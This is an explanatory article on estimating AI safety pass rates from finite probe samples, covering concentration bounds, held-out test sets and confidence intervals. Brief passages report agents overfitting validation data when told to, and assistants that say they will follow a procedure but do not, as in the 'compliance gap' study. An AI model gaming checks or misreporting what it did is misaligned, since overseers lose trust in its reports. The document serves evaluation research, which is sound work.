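# Estimating AI system behaviour from a finite sample of probes: concentration bounds, held-out test sets and probe overfitting

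## What a pass rate on a sample of probes is meant to show

Statistical evaluation of an AI system means running the system on a limited number of test inputs and using the results to infer how it behaves on a much larger range of untested inputs. The inference relies on ordinary sampling theory, which pollsters also use to estimate the views of an electorate from a thousand phone interviews. It is valid only under certain conditions. AI evaluations often violate these conditions, and a reader who sees only the published percentage usually cannot tell whether they were met.

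Such percentages are common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, reports a "harmless response rate". This is the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. People read these numbers as measures of how a model will treat requests in general, including future ones.

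### Probes, populations and pass rates

A probe is one test prompt, task or scenario, together with a rule that scores the system's response as pass or fail. (Activation probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal states, are something else.)

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how reliably an AI assistant refuses requests for help with fraud. She collects 1,000 such requests as probes, sends each to the assistant once, and scores a refusal as a pass. The assistant refuses 970. The measured pass rate, written *p̂* and pronounced "p-hat", is the share of sampled probes that the system passed, here 97%.

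The sample pass rate, *p̂*, describes only the 1,000 requests tested. The evaluator wants to make a claim about a wider population, which is a stated distribution of inputs. This distribution specifies how often each request occurs as well as which requests are possible. If the population is the fraud requests that users actually send, a clumsy phrasing that arrives a thousand times a day counts a thousand times as much as an ingenious one that arrives once a day. The population pass rate, *p*, is the probability that the system passes a probe drawn at random from this population. Nobody observes *p* directly, so the evaluator estimates it from *p̂*.

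*p* reflects chance in both the choice of request and the assistant's reply. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an assistant may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. This variation between replies can be large. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, points out that two runs of a single model on the same test sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

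For years, developers reported scores on language-model tests as if they were exact measurements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so that the score becomes an estimate of the underlying skill. Some later benchmarks adopt this idea explicitly. *L2-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks in second-language teaching, describes its tasks as drawn from a hypothetical super-population of language-education tasks, and scores each task over three separate runs to average out some of the randomness in the replies. Because nobody can actually sample from a hypothetical population, the benchmark's makers have to argue that their tasks behave like a random draw from it.

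An evaluator can also report results only for the probes tested, without making a claim about a wider population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call for evaluators to make their statistical assumptions explicit. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark while the same data leave open whether they differ on similar questions in general. Reporting that "this assistant refused 970 of these 1,000 requests" takes hardly any statistics, but claiming that "this assistant refuses about 97% of fraud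 requests" requires statistical inference from the sample to the population. Safety claims are nearly always of the second kind. NIST asks evaluators to define which accuracy they are reporting, which seems a modest request because a bare percentage so often leaves the reader to guess.

### Chance error and bias

A measured rate of 97% can mislead because of chance error or because of bias, and the remedies have nothing in common.

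Chance error is the difference between the measured pass rate and *p* that arises from which probes happen to be drawn. Suppose that *p* is 97%. A second evaluator who draws a fresh 1,000 requests from the same population might count 964 refusals, or 976, with nothing wrong in her method. The error can be much larger in a small sample. Ten probes cannot produce a measured rate of 97%, since the rate can only move in steps of ten percentage points. The chance that the assistant passes all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly three evaluators in four would report a perfect score for a system that fails three requests in every hundred. Larger samples reduce chance error because lucky and unlucky draws increasingly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, the subject of the next section, gives the number of probes that a chosen precision requires. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random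 thousand requests out of a million are about as informative as a random thousand out of a billion.

Bias is error that stays in the same direction however often the evaluator repeats the test. Suppose she wrote her 1,000 probes in English, but half of the fraud requests in her population arrive in other languages, in which the assistant refuses only 90% of the time. If it refuses 97% in English, then *p* is 93.5%. If she writes another ten thousand English probes, the measured rate will tend to get closer to 97%. The larger sample is worse in one respect, because she now reports the wrong number with a smaller error bar.

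The system card reports a gap of this kind. On the API (the direct connection for software developers), without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message), Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, with a stated uncertainty of ±0.73 points. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, the rate was 99.53%, ±0.08. Both figures are correct, because they describe two different systems that share one model. As an estimate for the consumer site, the API figure is too low by almost five points, more than six times the larger error bar, and running more API probes would not reduce that error.

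The scoring rule can shift a rate just as much. Anthropic describes its grading on this test as deliberately conservative. In one scenario, the model declined to name a requested injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. The grading flagged many replies for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have given the same replies a higher pass rate. The evaluator has to decide what the test is meant to measure before she can say which rule is biased and whether the result is too high or too low.

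Publishing only the best score from several versions also biases the pass rate upward. Suppose the assistant's developer tests twenty versions on the same 1,000 probes and publishes the best score. The winning version probably did well partly by luck with those probes, so it would probably score lower on new ones. Adding probes reduces this bias, unlike the bias from English-only probes, but the usual error bar for a single version doesn't account for it.

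### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning developers have long guarded against that last problem by dividing their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that learning adjusts. They use the validation data to compare candidate models and choose settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test data back until the end, to estimate how the finished model performs on cases that played no part in making it. For one image-recognition task, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used 50,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for the final check. In the textbook routine, as the paper describes it, the developer uses the test set only once. A developer who sees a disappointing test score, changes the model and tests again is using the test set as a second validation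 set.

Schmidt (2025) explains in *Testing for Overfitting* that if a model is fixed before the test cases are drawn, its scores on them are independent draws from a single distribution, so the usual laws about averages apply. If a procedure instead picks the model using those cases, different cases would have produced a different model, and the scores are no longer independent draws. This is true whether the procedure automatically adjusts millions of parameters or consists of a person glancing at the validation scores and changing one setting. Schmidt concludes that to get a valid sample, one has to fix the model permanently before measuring it.

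The same division applies to probes. A tuning set consists of probes whose results may be used to change or choose the system, so it serves as both training and validation data. A held-out set consists of probes whose results and contents have had no influence on the system under test. Contents matter for language models because much of their training text comes from the public internet. If a developer's training data includes a published set of probes, the system may have learned the answers even if nobody looked at a score. Some evaluators therefore keep their probes secret. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, relies on datasets that model developers cannot access.

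A set of probes is held out relative to a particular system, and it may not be held out for a later version. The evaluator's 1,000 fraud requests may be held out for the assistant she tests in March. If the developer reads her report and fixes the 30 failures, the same requests become part of the tuning set for the April version.

### The argument from sample to population

With these terms in place, the reasoning that leads from 970 passes to a claim about the population has four premises:

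1. The probes are a random draw from the stated population, and the score measures the intended behaviour.
2. The draws are independent of one another.
3. The system, the scoring rule and the number of probes were fixed without using these probes' results.
4. Each score lies between 0 and 1.

The conclusion is that *p̂* is probably close to *p*. It is only close because a sample almost never matches the population exactly. "Probably" is needed because a rare sample will be badly unlucky, for example by missing most of the requests that defeat the assistant. It means that if the evaluator drew 1,000 probes again and again, most of her measured rates would be near *p*.

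Premise 1 sets one requirement for the sampling and another for the score. The English-only probes violate the first because they are not a random draw from the right population. The second can fail even when the sampling is perfect. An assistant that refused every message would pass all 1,000 probes, and its score would measure refusal of fraud requests but not good judgement about them. This is why Anthropic also runs a set of benign requests on sensitive subjects and counts refusals there as failures; Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of them on claude.ai. Scores can also be wrong because evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, and that model makes mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below some tolerance.

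Independence, in premise 2, means that drawing one probe makes no other probe more or less likely to be drawn. Suppose the 1,000 requests are 100 requests in ten paraphrases each. An assistant that fails on one wording will often fail on the others, so the evaluator has less evidence than 1,000 independent probes would give her, perhaps not much more than 100 would. The testing procedure can cause the same problem if she sends all the requests in one long conversation, where an early refusal may influence later replies.

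Premise 3 causes the most trouble in this subject. Choosing the best of twenty versions breaks it, and so does training on the probes' text, because the system then depends on the sample that is supposed to test it. Evaluators can also break it on their own. Our evaluator might reread the 30 failures, decide that 12 of them were acceptable replies, and report 98.2% without checking the 970 passes for replies that should have failed. Or she might keep adding probes and stop when the running pass rate looks good. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, AI agents that had access to the validation data and were instructed to maximise the validation result at all costs produced models whose validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. That overfitting was deliberate; a later section explains how choosing and tuning can inflate a pass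 rate unintentionally.

Pass-or-fail probes automatically satisfy premise 4, since a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The premise rules out averages that a single extreme case can dominate. If the evaluator scored each reply by the money a fraudster could make with it, one catastrophic reply in a hundred thousand might outweigh all the others, and a sample of 1,000 would most likely miss it. Graded scores also need checking. The scoring rule of *L2-Bench* divides the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the sum of the positive weights alone, which suggests that some criteria carry negative weights. A response that met only those criteria would score below zero unless the scorer raised negative scores to zero. Scores with a known range other than 0 to 1 can be used too, since the evaluator can rescale them.

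The premises do not depend on how the system works internally, so they apply in the same way to a language model, an image classifier or a group of human clerks. Failures need not be spread evenly, and nobody needs to understand why they happen. This makes the argument attractive for AI systems, whose developers often cannot explain a given response. But it depends entirely on how people chose the probes and what they did with them beforehand, which is hard to tell from the scores. A result of 970 passes and 30 failures looks the same whether it came from the first version of the assistant or the best of twenty.

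## Hoeffding's inequality and the number of probes it asks for

Hoeffding's inequality quantifies the "probably" in that conclusion. Wassily Hoeffding proved it in 1963, along with several related results on sums of bounded random quantities. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that nobody improved on these results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted some missing factors in two of them.

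Suppose that the four premises hold and that the evaluator has chosen a margin, *ε*, in advance. For a margin of five percentage points, *ε* = 0.05. With *n* probes,

P(*p̂* − *p* ≥ *ε*) ≤ exp(−2*nε*²)

P is probability, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The left side is the probability that the measured pass rate overstates the population pass rate by *ε* or more. With 1,000 probes and a margin of five percentage points, 2*nε*² is 5, so this probability is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

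The same limit applies to the probability that the measured rate is too low by *ε* or more. Adding the two gives the two-sided version, which covers errors in either direction:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

The right side contains only the number of probes and the margin, so the evaluator doesn't need to know *p*. In the University of Michigan lecture notes *Hoeffding's Inequality*, Scott and Zimmer (2014) stress that the probability concerns the draw of the data. The population pass rate is fixed.

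### The proof

The full proof is short and shows where each premise matters. Let *X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ be the scores on the *n* probes, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. By premise 1, each score has the expected value *p*. Premise 3 lets us treat *p* and *n* as constants. Let *S* be the sum of the differences *X*ᵢ − *p*, which is the number of passes above the expected number. The measured rate exceeds *p* by at least *ε* exactly when *S* ≥ *nε*. For 1,000 probes and a margin of five percentage points, that means at least 50 more passes than expected.

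**Markov's inequality.** If the average income in a town is $50,000, and nobody has a negative income, then at most one resident in ten can earn $500,000 or more. Any more such residents would push the average above $50,000 by themselves. In general, if a random quantity *U* is never negative, then P(*U* ≥ *t*) ≤ E[*U*]/*t* for any positive *t*, where E[*U*] is the expected value of *U*. The excess *S* can be negative, so the proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(*λS*) instead, where *λ* is any positive number. This exponential is always positive, and it rises with *S*, so *S* reaches *nε* exactly when exp(*λS*) reaches exp(*λnε*). Therefore

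P(*S* ≥ *nε*) ≤ exp(−*λnε*) × E[exp(*λS*)]

Squaring *S* instead of taking an exponential gives Chebyshev's inequality, an older and weaker result. If the evaluator knows nothing about *p*, Chebyshev's inequality with 1,000 probes and a five-point margin limits the probability of an error in either direction to 10%. The two-sided Hoeffding bound is 1.3%.

**Independence.** The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, and for independent quantities the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Premise 2 therefore allows the proof to deal with one probe at a time:

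E[exp(*λS*)] = E[exp(*λ*(*X*₁ − *p*))] × … × E[exp(*λ*(*X*ₙ − *p*))]

If passes tended to cluster, the large factors would occur together, and the left side could be much larger than the right. The later section on independence covers this case.

**Hoeffding's lemma.** Each factor on the right is at most exp(*λ*²/8), whatever the value of *p*. Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, gives a compact proof for pass-or-fail scores. Such a score equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so E[exp(*λX*)] = 1 − *p* + *p* exp(*λ*). Call the natural logarithm of this expression *ψ*(*λ*). At *λ* = 0 it has the value 0 and the slope *p*. Its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, works out as *x*(1 − *x*), where

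*x* = *p* exp(*λ*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(*λ*))

Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x*(1 − *x*) is at most ¼. A curve that starts at 0 with slope *p*, and whose second derivative is at most ¼, cannot rise above *pλ* + *λ*²/8. Replacing *X* with *X* − *p* removes the term *pλ*, which leaves *λ*²/8.

Premise 4 extends the lemma to graded scores. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. A graded score with mean *p* therefore cannot have a larger expected exponential than a pass-or-fail score with the same mean. If scores had no upper limit, the mean would not bound the expected exponential.

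**The best value of *λ*.** Multiplying the *n* factors together and putting them into the result from Markov's inequality gives

P(*S* ≥ *nε*) ≤ exp(−*λnε* + *nλ*²/8)

This holds for every positive *λ*, so we can choose the value that minimises the right side. The exponent is a parabola in *λ* with its lowest point at *λ* = 4*ε*. Its value there is −4*nε*² + 2*nε*² = −2*nε*², which gives the one-sided inequality. The same argument applied to failures instead of passes gives the bound for errors in the other direction.

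The ¼ in the lemma is a worst case. The variance of a pass-or-fail score, which measures how much it scatters around its mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). This is ¼ when the system passes half the time, but only about 0.03 when it passes 97% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality therefore allows for far more chance error than a very reliable system produces. Scott and Zimmer mention tighter bounds that use the variance, but the evaluator cannot compute them directly because the variance depends on the unknown *p*. The next section describes sharper intervals that do not require knowing *p*.

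### Choosing the number of probes

An evaluator usually starts from the precision she wants. Let *δ* be the error probability she is willing to accept, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting 2 exp(−2*nε*²) equal to *δ* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is rounded up to a whole number. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, use this formula to decide how large a machine-learning test set should be. How large to make the validation and test sets was among the questions they heard most often from the developers they worked with, and "as large as possible" is not much of an answer.

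| Margin, either direction | *δ* = 0.05 (95% confidence) | *δ* = 0.01 (99%) | *δ* = 0.001 (99.9%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 2,944 | 4,223 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

The number of probes rises quickly down each column as the margin shrinks. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many probes, and going from five points to one takes 25 times as many. This is because independent errors only partly cancel. With four times as many probes, the typical excess or shortfall in the number of passes doubles, so the error in the pass rate halves. A margin of a tenth of a point at 95% confidence would take more than 1.8 million probes. Hubis and colleagues warn that standard inequalities can require millions of labelled examples, which few projects can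 afford.

Across each row, the number of probes grows slowly as confidence rises. Going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the permitted error probability *δ* to a fifth but takes only 44% more probes, because *δ* enters the formula through a logarithm. At a one-point margin, each tenfold cut in *δ* adds about 11,500 probes, whether it takes *δ* from 1% to 0.1% or from one in a million to one in ten million.

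The exponential in the proof allows much higher confidence with a relatively small increase in the margin, as a comparison by Sutherland shows. If the sample size stays the same, reducing *δ* from 10% to 0.001% makes the margin 100 times as wide with Chebyshev's inequality, but only about twice as wide with the exponential method. An evaluator who can run enough probes for 95% confidence can therefore often run enough for 99%, and probably should if a wrong answer would do serious harm.

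Hubis and colleagues note that the formula holds only if the developer uses the test set once. Testing several versions at once requires more probes, even if nobody changes a version in response to the results, as a later section explains.

### The margin for 970 passes out of 1,000

Our evaluator already has her 1,000 probes, so she can solve for the margin instead. She mainly wants to know how low the assistant's true refusal rate might be, and for that she needs only the one-sided inequality. Setting exp(−2*nε*²) equal to *δ* gives

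*ε* = √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

For *n* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 0.0387, or 3.9 percentage points. Subtracting it from the measured 97%, she can report with 95% confidence that the assistant refuses at least 93.1% of the fraud requests in her population.

She observed a failure rate of 3%, but the bound allows a rate of up to 6.9%, more than twice as high. If users sent 100,000 such requests, the assistant might comply with 3,000 of them or nearly 6,900. Much of that gap comes from the lemma's assumption of worst-case variance, and the sharper intervals in the next section narrow it without new probes.

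If she also wanted an upper limit, she would use the two-sided margin, which is 4.3 points. The interval would run from 92.7% to 101.3%, with the upper end capped at 100%. The lower limit falls slightly because the 5% error probability is divided between the two directions. She should decide which limits she needs before she looks at the results. An evaluator who reports a lower limit when the score is good and an upper limit when it is bad has two chances to be wrong, each with a probability of up to 5%.

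Here too, raising the confidence level to 99% widens the margin only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.8 points, and she can report a refusal rate of at least 92.2%.

### The meaning of 95% confidence

The 95% describes the evaluator's procedure. She draws 1,000 probes, computes the pass rate, subtracts 3.9 points and states that *p* is at least as high as the result. If she repeated this many times with fresh probes, her statement would be false in at most 5% of the repetitions. Once she has her result, 93.1% and *p* are both fixed numbers and the statement is either true or false, so the 95% does not imply a 95% probability that this assistant's refusal rate is at least 93.1%.

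Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistake the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating the average of a continuous quantity from two independent measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the interval contains all the real numbers. Otherwise, it is empty. The interval contains the average half the time, so the procedure meets the definition of a 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average, so the 50% figure is useless once the measurements have been taken.

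No serious evaluator would use that procedure, but the same gap can appear in ordinary testing. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 assistants, of which 990 have a population pass rate of exactly 90% and ten have a rate of 99%. Its procedure errs in exactly 5% of repetitions and uses enough probes to recognise the good assistants reliably. About 50 of the weaker assistants will by chance receive a lower limit above 90%, as will the ten good ones. For a customer who looks only at these 60 assistants, about five in six of the limits are false, even though the laboratory's overall error rate is 5%.

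To put a probability on this particular *p*, the customer would need to know something about how common good assistants are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, explains that this calculation requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value was before the test. The result is a Bayesian credible interval, not a confidence interval, even if the numbers are similar.

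Morey and colleagues quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, on whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed from a sample: "The answer is obviously in the negative." He meant the intervals as a rule of behaviour, in which the user acts as if the announced statement were true and accepts a known rate of error in the long run. This suits an agency that tests many systems. The inequality holds for every value of *p*, so even if the systems differ, at most 5% of the agency's announcements will be false in the long run. A hospital buying a single assistant benefits less because it relies on only one announcement.

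Readers of evaluation reports will often miss the distinction. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of statistical methods. Misunderstandings were widespread in every group, and participants often thought that a given confidence interval contains the true value with the stated probability.

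A simpler misreading may matter most for AI evaluation: overlooking that the 95% is conditional on the premises. With a large enough sample of English-only probes, the evaluator would be wrong in close to 100% of repetitions.

### Bounds that exceed 1

With too few probes, Hoeffding's inequality is still true but useless to the evaluator. For a five-point margin in either direction, its upper bound, 2 exp(−2*nε*²), is greater than 1 when she has 138 probes or fewer. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous, because every probability is at most 1 anyway.

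Shin (2026) computed a bound of this kind in *The Compliance Gap*, a study of whether AI assistants follow a procedure they have agreed to follow, such as opening fifty files one at a time instead of processing them in a batch. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the assistant says it will follow the procedure, minus the share in which its action log shows that it did. The first experiment had 240 sessions, ten for each combination of six models and four phrasings of the request.

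Because the gap is a difference between two rates, Shin allowed each rate half of the margin. Putting *ε*/2 into the two-sided inequality gives 2 exp(−*nε*²/2) for each rate, and adding the two gives 4 exp(−*nε*²/2). For 240 sessions and a five-point margin, this bound is about 2.96, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Shin acknowledges that the bound is loose. For all 2,031 sessions in the study it falls to about 0.32, so the estimate could still miss by more than five points almost a third of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take 3,506 sessions.

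Part of the problem comes from bounding two rates separately. Each session yields a single difference, which is 1 if the assistant agreed and did not comply, 0 if its words matched its actions, and −1 if it complied without having agreed. Rescaling these differences to run from 0 to 1 and applying the inequality once gives 2 exp(−*nε*²/2), half of Shin's figure. For 240 sessions that is still 1.48. At least with this inequality, rearranging the algebra cannot make up for the small sample.

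Shin relies instead on a bootstrap interval. A researcher computes one by resampling the observed sessions with replacement thousands of times and measuring how much the estimate varies. Bootstrap intervals are usually much narrower than Hoeffding's, but in small samples they can be far too narrow. In the ten sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4 received the plain request, it agreed to the procedure every time and never followed it. Every resample of those sessions therefore has a gap of exactly 100 points between agreeing and following, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same ten differences, gives a lower bound on the gap of only 22 points at 95% confidence.

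## Tighter bounds, and what zero observed failures proves

Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst-case variance, so it is looser than necessary for our evaluator. In a sample of 1,000, the typical chance error is about 1.6 percentage points for an assistant that refuses half of the fraud requests, but only about 0.5 points for one that refuses 97%. The three bounds below account for this difference and rest on the same four premises.

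### Three sharper limits

**The empirical Bernstein bound** estimates the variance from the sample. In a version that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(2*V* ln(2/*δ*) / *n*) − 7 ln(2/*δ*) / (3(*n* − 1))

*V* is the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and *p̂*, divided by *n* − 1. For 970 passes out of 1,000, *V* is about 0.029. With *δ* = 0.05, the square-root term is 1.5 percentage points and the last term is 0.9, so the evaluator can report a refusal rate of at least 94.7%. The last term allows for error in the variance estimate. It is the larger of the two terms in small samples but shrinks faster as *n* grows.

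**The Chernoff bound with relative entropy** comes from the same proof as Hoeffding's inequality, with one step left out. Hoeffding's lemma replaces the exact expected exponential of a pass-or-fail score, 1 − *p* + *p* exp(*λ*), with something simpler and larger. If we keep the exact expression and choose the best *λ*, we get, for any rate *a* above *p*,

P(*p̂* ≥ *a*) ≤ exp(−*n* × KL(*a*‖*p*))

where

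KL(*a*‖*p*) = *a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))

KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between pass rates *a* and *p*. It is zero when the two are equal and is always at least 2(*a* − *p*)², so this bound is never weaker than Hoeffding's.

To get a lower limit on *p* from the Chernoff bound, the evaluator takes each possible value below 97% and calculates the most probable a measured rate of 97% or more could be. If *p* were 95%, the Chernoff bound would put that probability at 0.8% at most, so she can rule that value out, which she could not do with Hoeffding's inequality because it allows up to 45%. The Chernoff bound reaches her 5% cutoff when *p* is about 95.5%, which is her new lower limit.

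**The Clopper–Pearson limit** uses no approximation. When the premises hold, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution, so the evaluator can compute the exact probability of 970 or more passes for any *p*. In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed setting the limit at the value of *p* for which this probability equals *δ*. Here the limit is about 96.0%. It is also the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 970 and 31, which any statistics package can compute.

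The table gives one-sided lower limits on the pass rate at 95% confidence.

| Method | 97 of 100 passed | 970 of 1,000 passed | 1,000 of 1,000 passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoeffding | 84.8% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 83.6% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Chernoff with relative entropy | 90.9% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 92.4% | 96.0% | 99.7% |

Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice for pass-or-fail probes. It lowers the failure rate that our evaluator has to allow for from 6.9% to about 4%. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for planning a test, because it gives a sample size without an estimate of *p*.

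Clopper–Pearson does not apply to graded scores, because their total does not follow a binomial distribution. The Chernoff bound does apply, for the same reason that Hoeffding's lemma does, but it assumes as much variance as pass-or-fail scores would have, and graded scores often have far less. Suppose 1,000 essays score 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Hoeffding's lower limit on the population average is 66.1%, the Chernoff limit is 66.4%, and the empirical Bernstein limit is 68.3%. With only a hundred probes, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound can make it looser than Hoeffding's, as the first column of the table shows. An evaluator with graded scores should therefore choose the method in advance, just as she chooses between upper and lower limits.

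### Why normal error bars fail

Most published error bars use none of these methods. They rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The usual 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

The approximation improves as *n* grows, but the theorem gives no minimum sample size. The formula also uses the measured rate to estimate the variance, so a sample with unusually few failures makes the system look too reliable and the interval too narrow. If every probe passes, the interval has zero width.

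Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed error bars for a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and found both this collapse and intervals that extended outside 0 to 100%. They then tested the formula on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short.

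The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all pass rates, and it is larger near the top of the range, where safety evaluators mostly work. If *p* is 97% and the evaluator runs 100 probes, a binomial calculation shows that the 95% interval contains *p* only about 80% of the time. Almost one sample in five has at most one failure, which puts the whole interval above 97%. Nearly all the misses are of this kind, and they make the system look safer than it is.

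With 970 passes out of 1,000, the normal approximation gives a one-sided lower limit of 96.1%, close to the exact limit of 96.0%. Its accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of probes. If no probe fails, the normal interval has zero width, whether there were ten probes or a thousand.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which keeps the normal curve but uses the variance that each candidate value of *p* would imply. They consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious because its intervals are wider on average than they need to be. This is a fair point for error bars on a chart of thirty models. For a safety guarantee I would still choose Clopper–Pearson, because its error probability never exceeds *δ*, whatever *p* is. After 1,000 clean probes, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit on the failure rate is 0.27%. A system that fails just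 over 0.27% of the time has a 6.7% chance of producing 1,000 clean probes, so for that system the Wilson limit is wrong more often than the nominal 5%.

### No failures at all

The case of zero failures is simple enough to derive in two lines. Suppose the system fails a fraction *q* of the population. It passes one random probe with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent probes with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *q* gives the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves open:

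*q* = 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the assistant had refused all 1,000 fraud requests, the evaluator could report a failure rate below 0.3%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses *δ*/2 in place of *δ* because it treats the limit as one end of a two-sided interval. The rule then becomes about 3.7/*n*, so 1,000 probes without a failure give a limit of 0.37%.

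To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at one-sided 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 29,956 probes with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million. A single failure among the 29,956 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 requests, ten times better than the target, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once during the test.

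A small failure rate can also mean many failures if the system is used often enough. If people use the assistant ten million times, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000. To show that ten million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, the evaluator would need about 30 million probes without a failure. In general, to show this she has to test about three times as many requests as the system will receive, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

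### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass-or-fail result discards information that could be useful about how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when tested, even if one produces a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference directly, using a prompt's elicitation probability, which it defines as the chance that a reply to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. With access to the model's probabilities for each token (a word or word fragment), she can also compute the chance of one particular reply.

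The next step is to measure how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts sampled. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a typical thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved while the number of prompts has grown tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Testing 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no failures, yet a product receiving 100,000 such prompts is forecast to receive one that elicits the behaviour about one time in ten.

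Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability *p*ₑ into a score, −ln(−ln *p*ₑ). They take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer prompts. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The method assumes that the shape here is the Gumbel, for which the line is straight, and that the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail to estimate its slope.

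The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and compared the forecasts with results from separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

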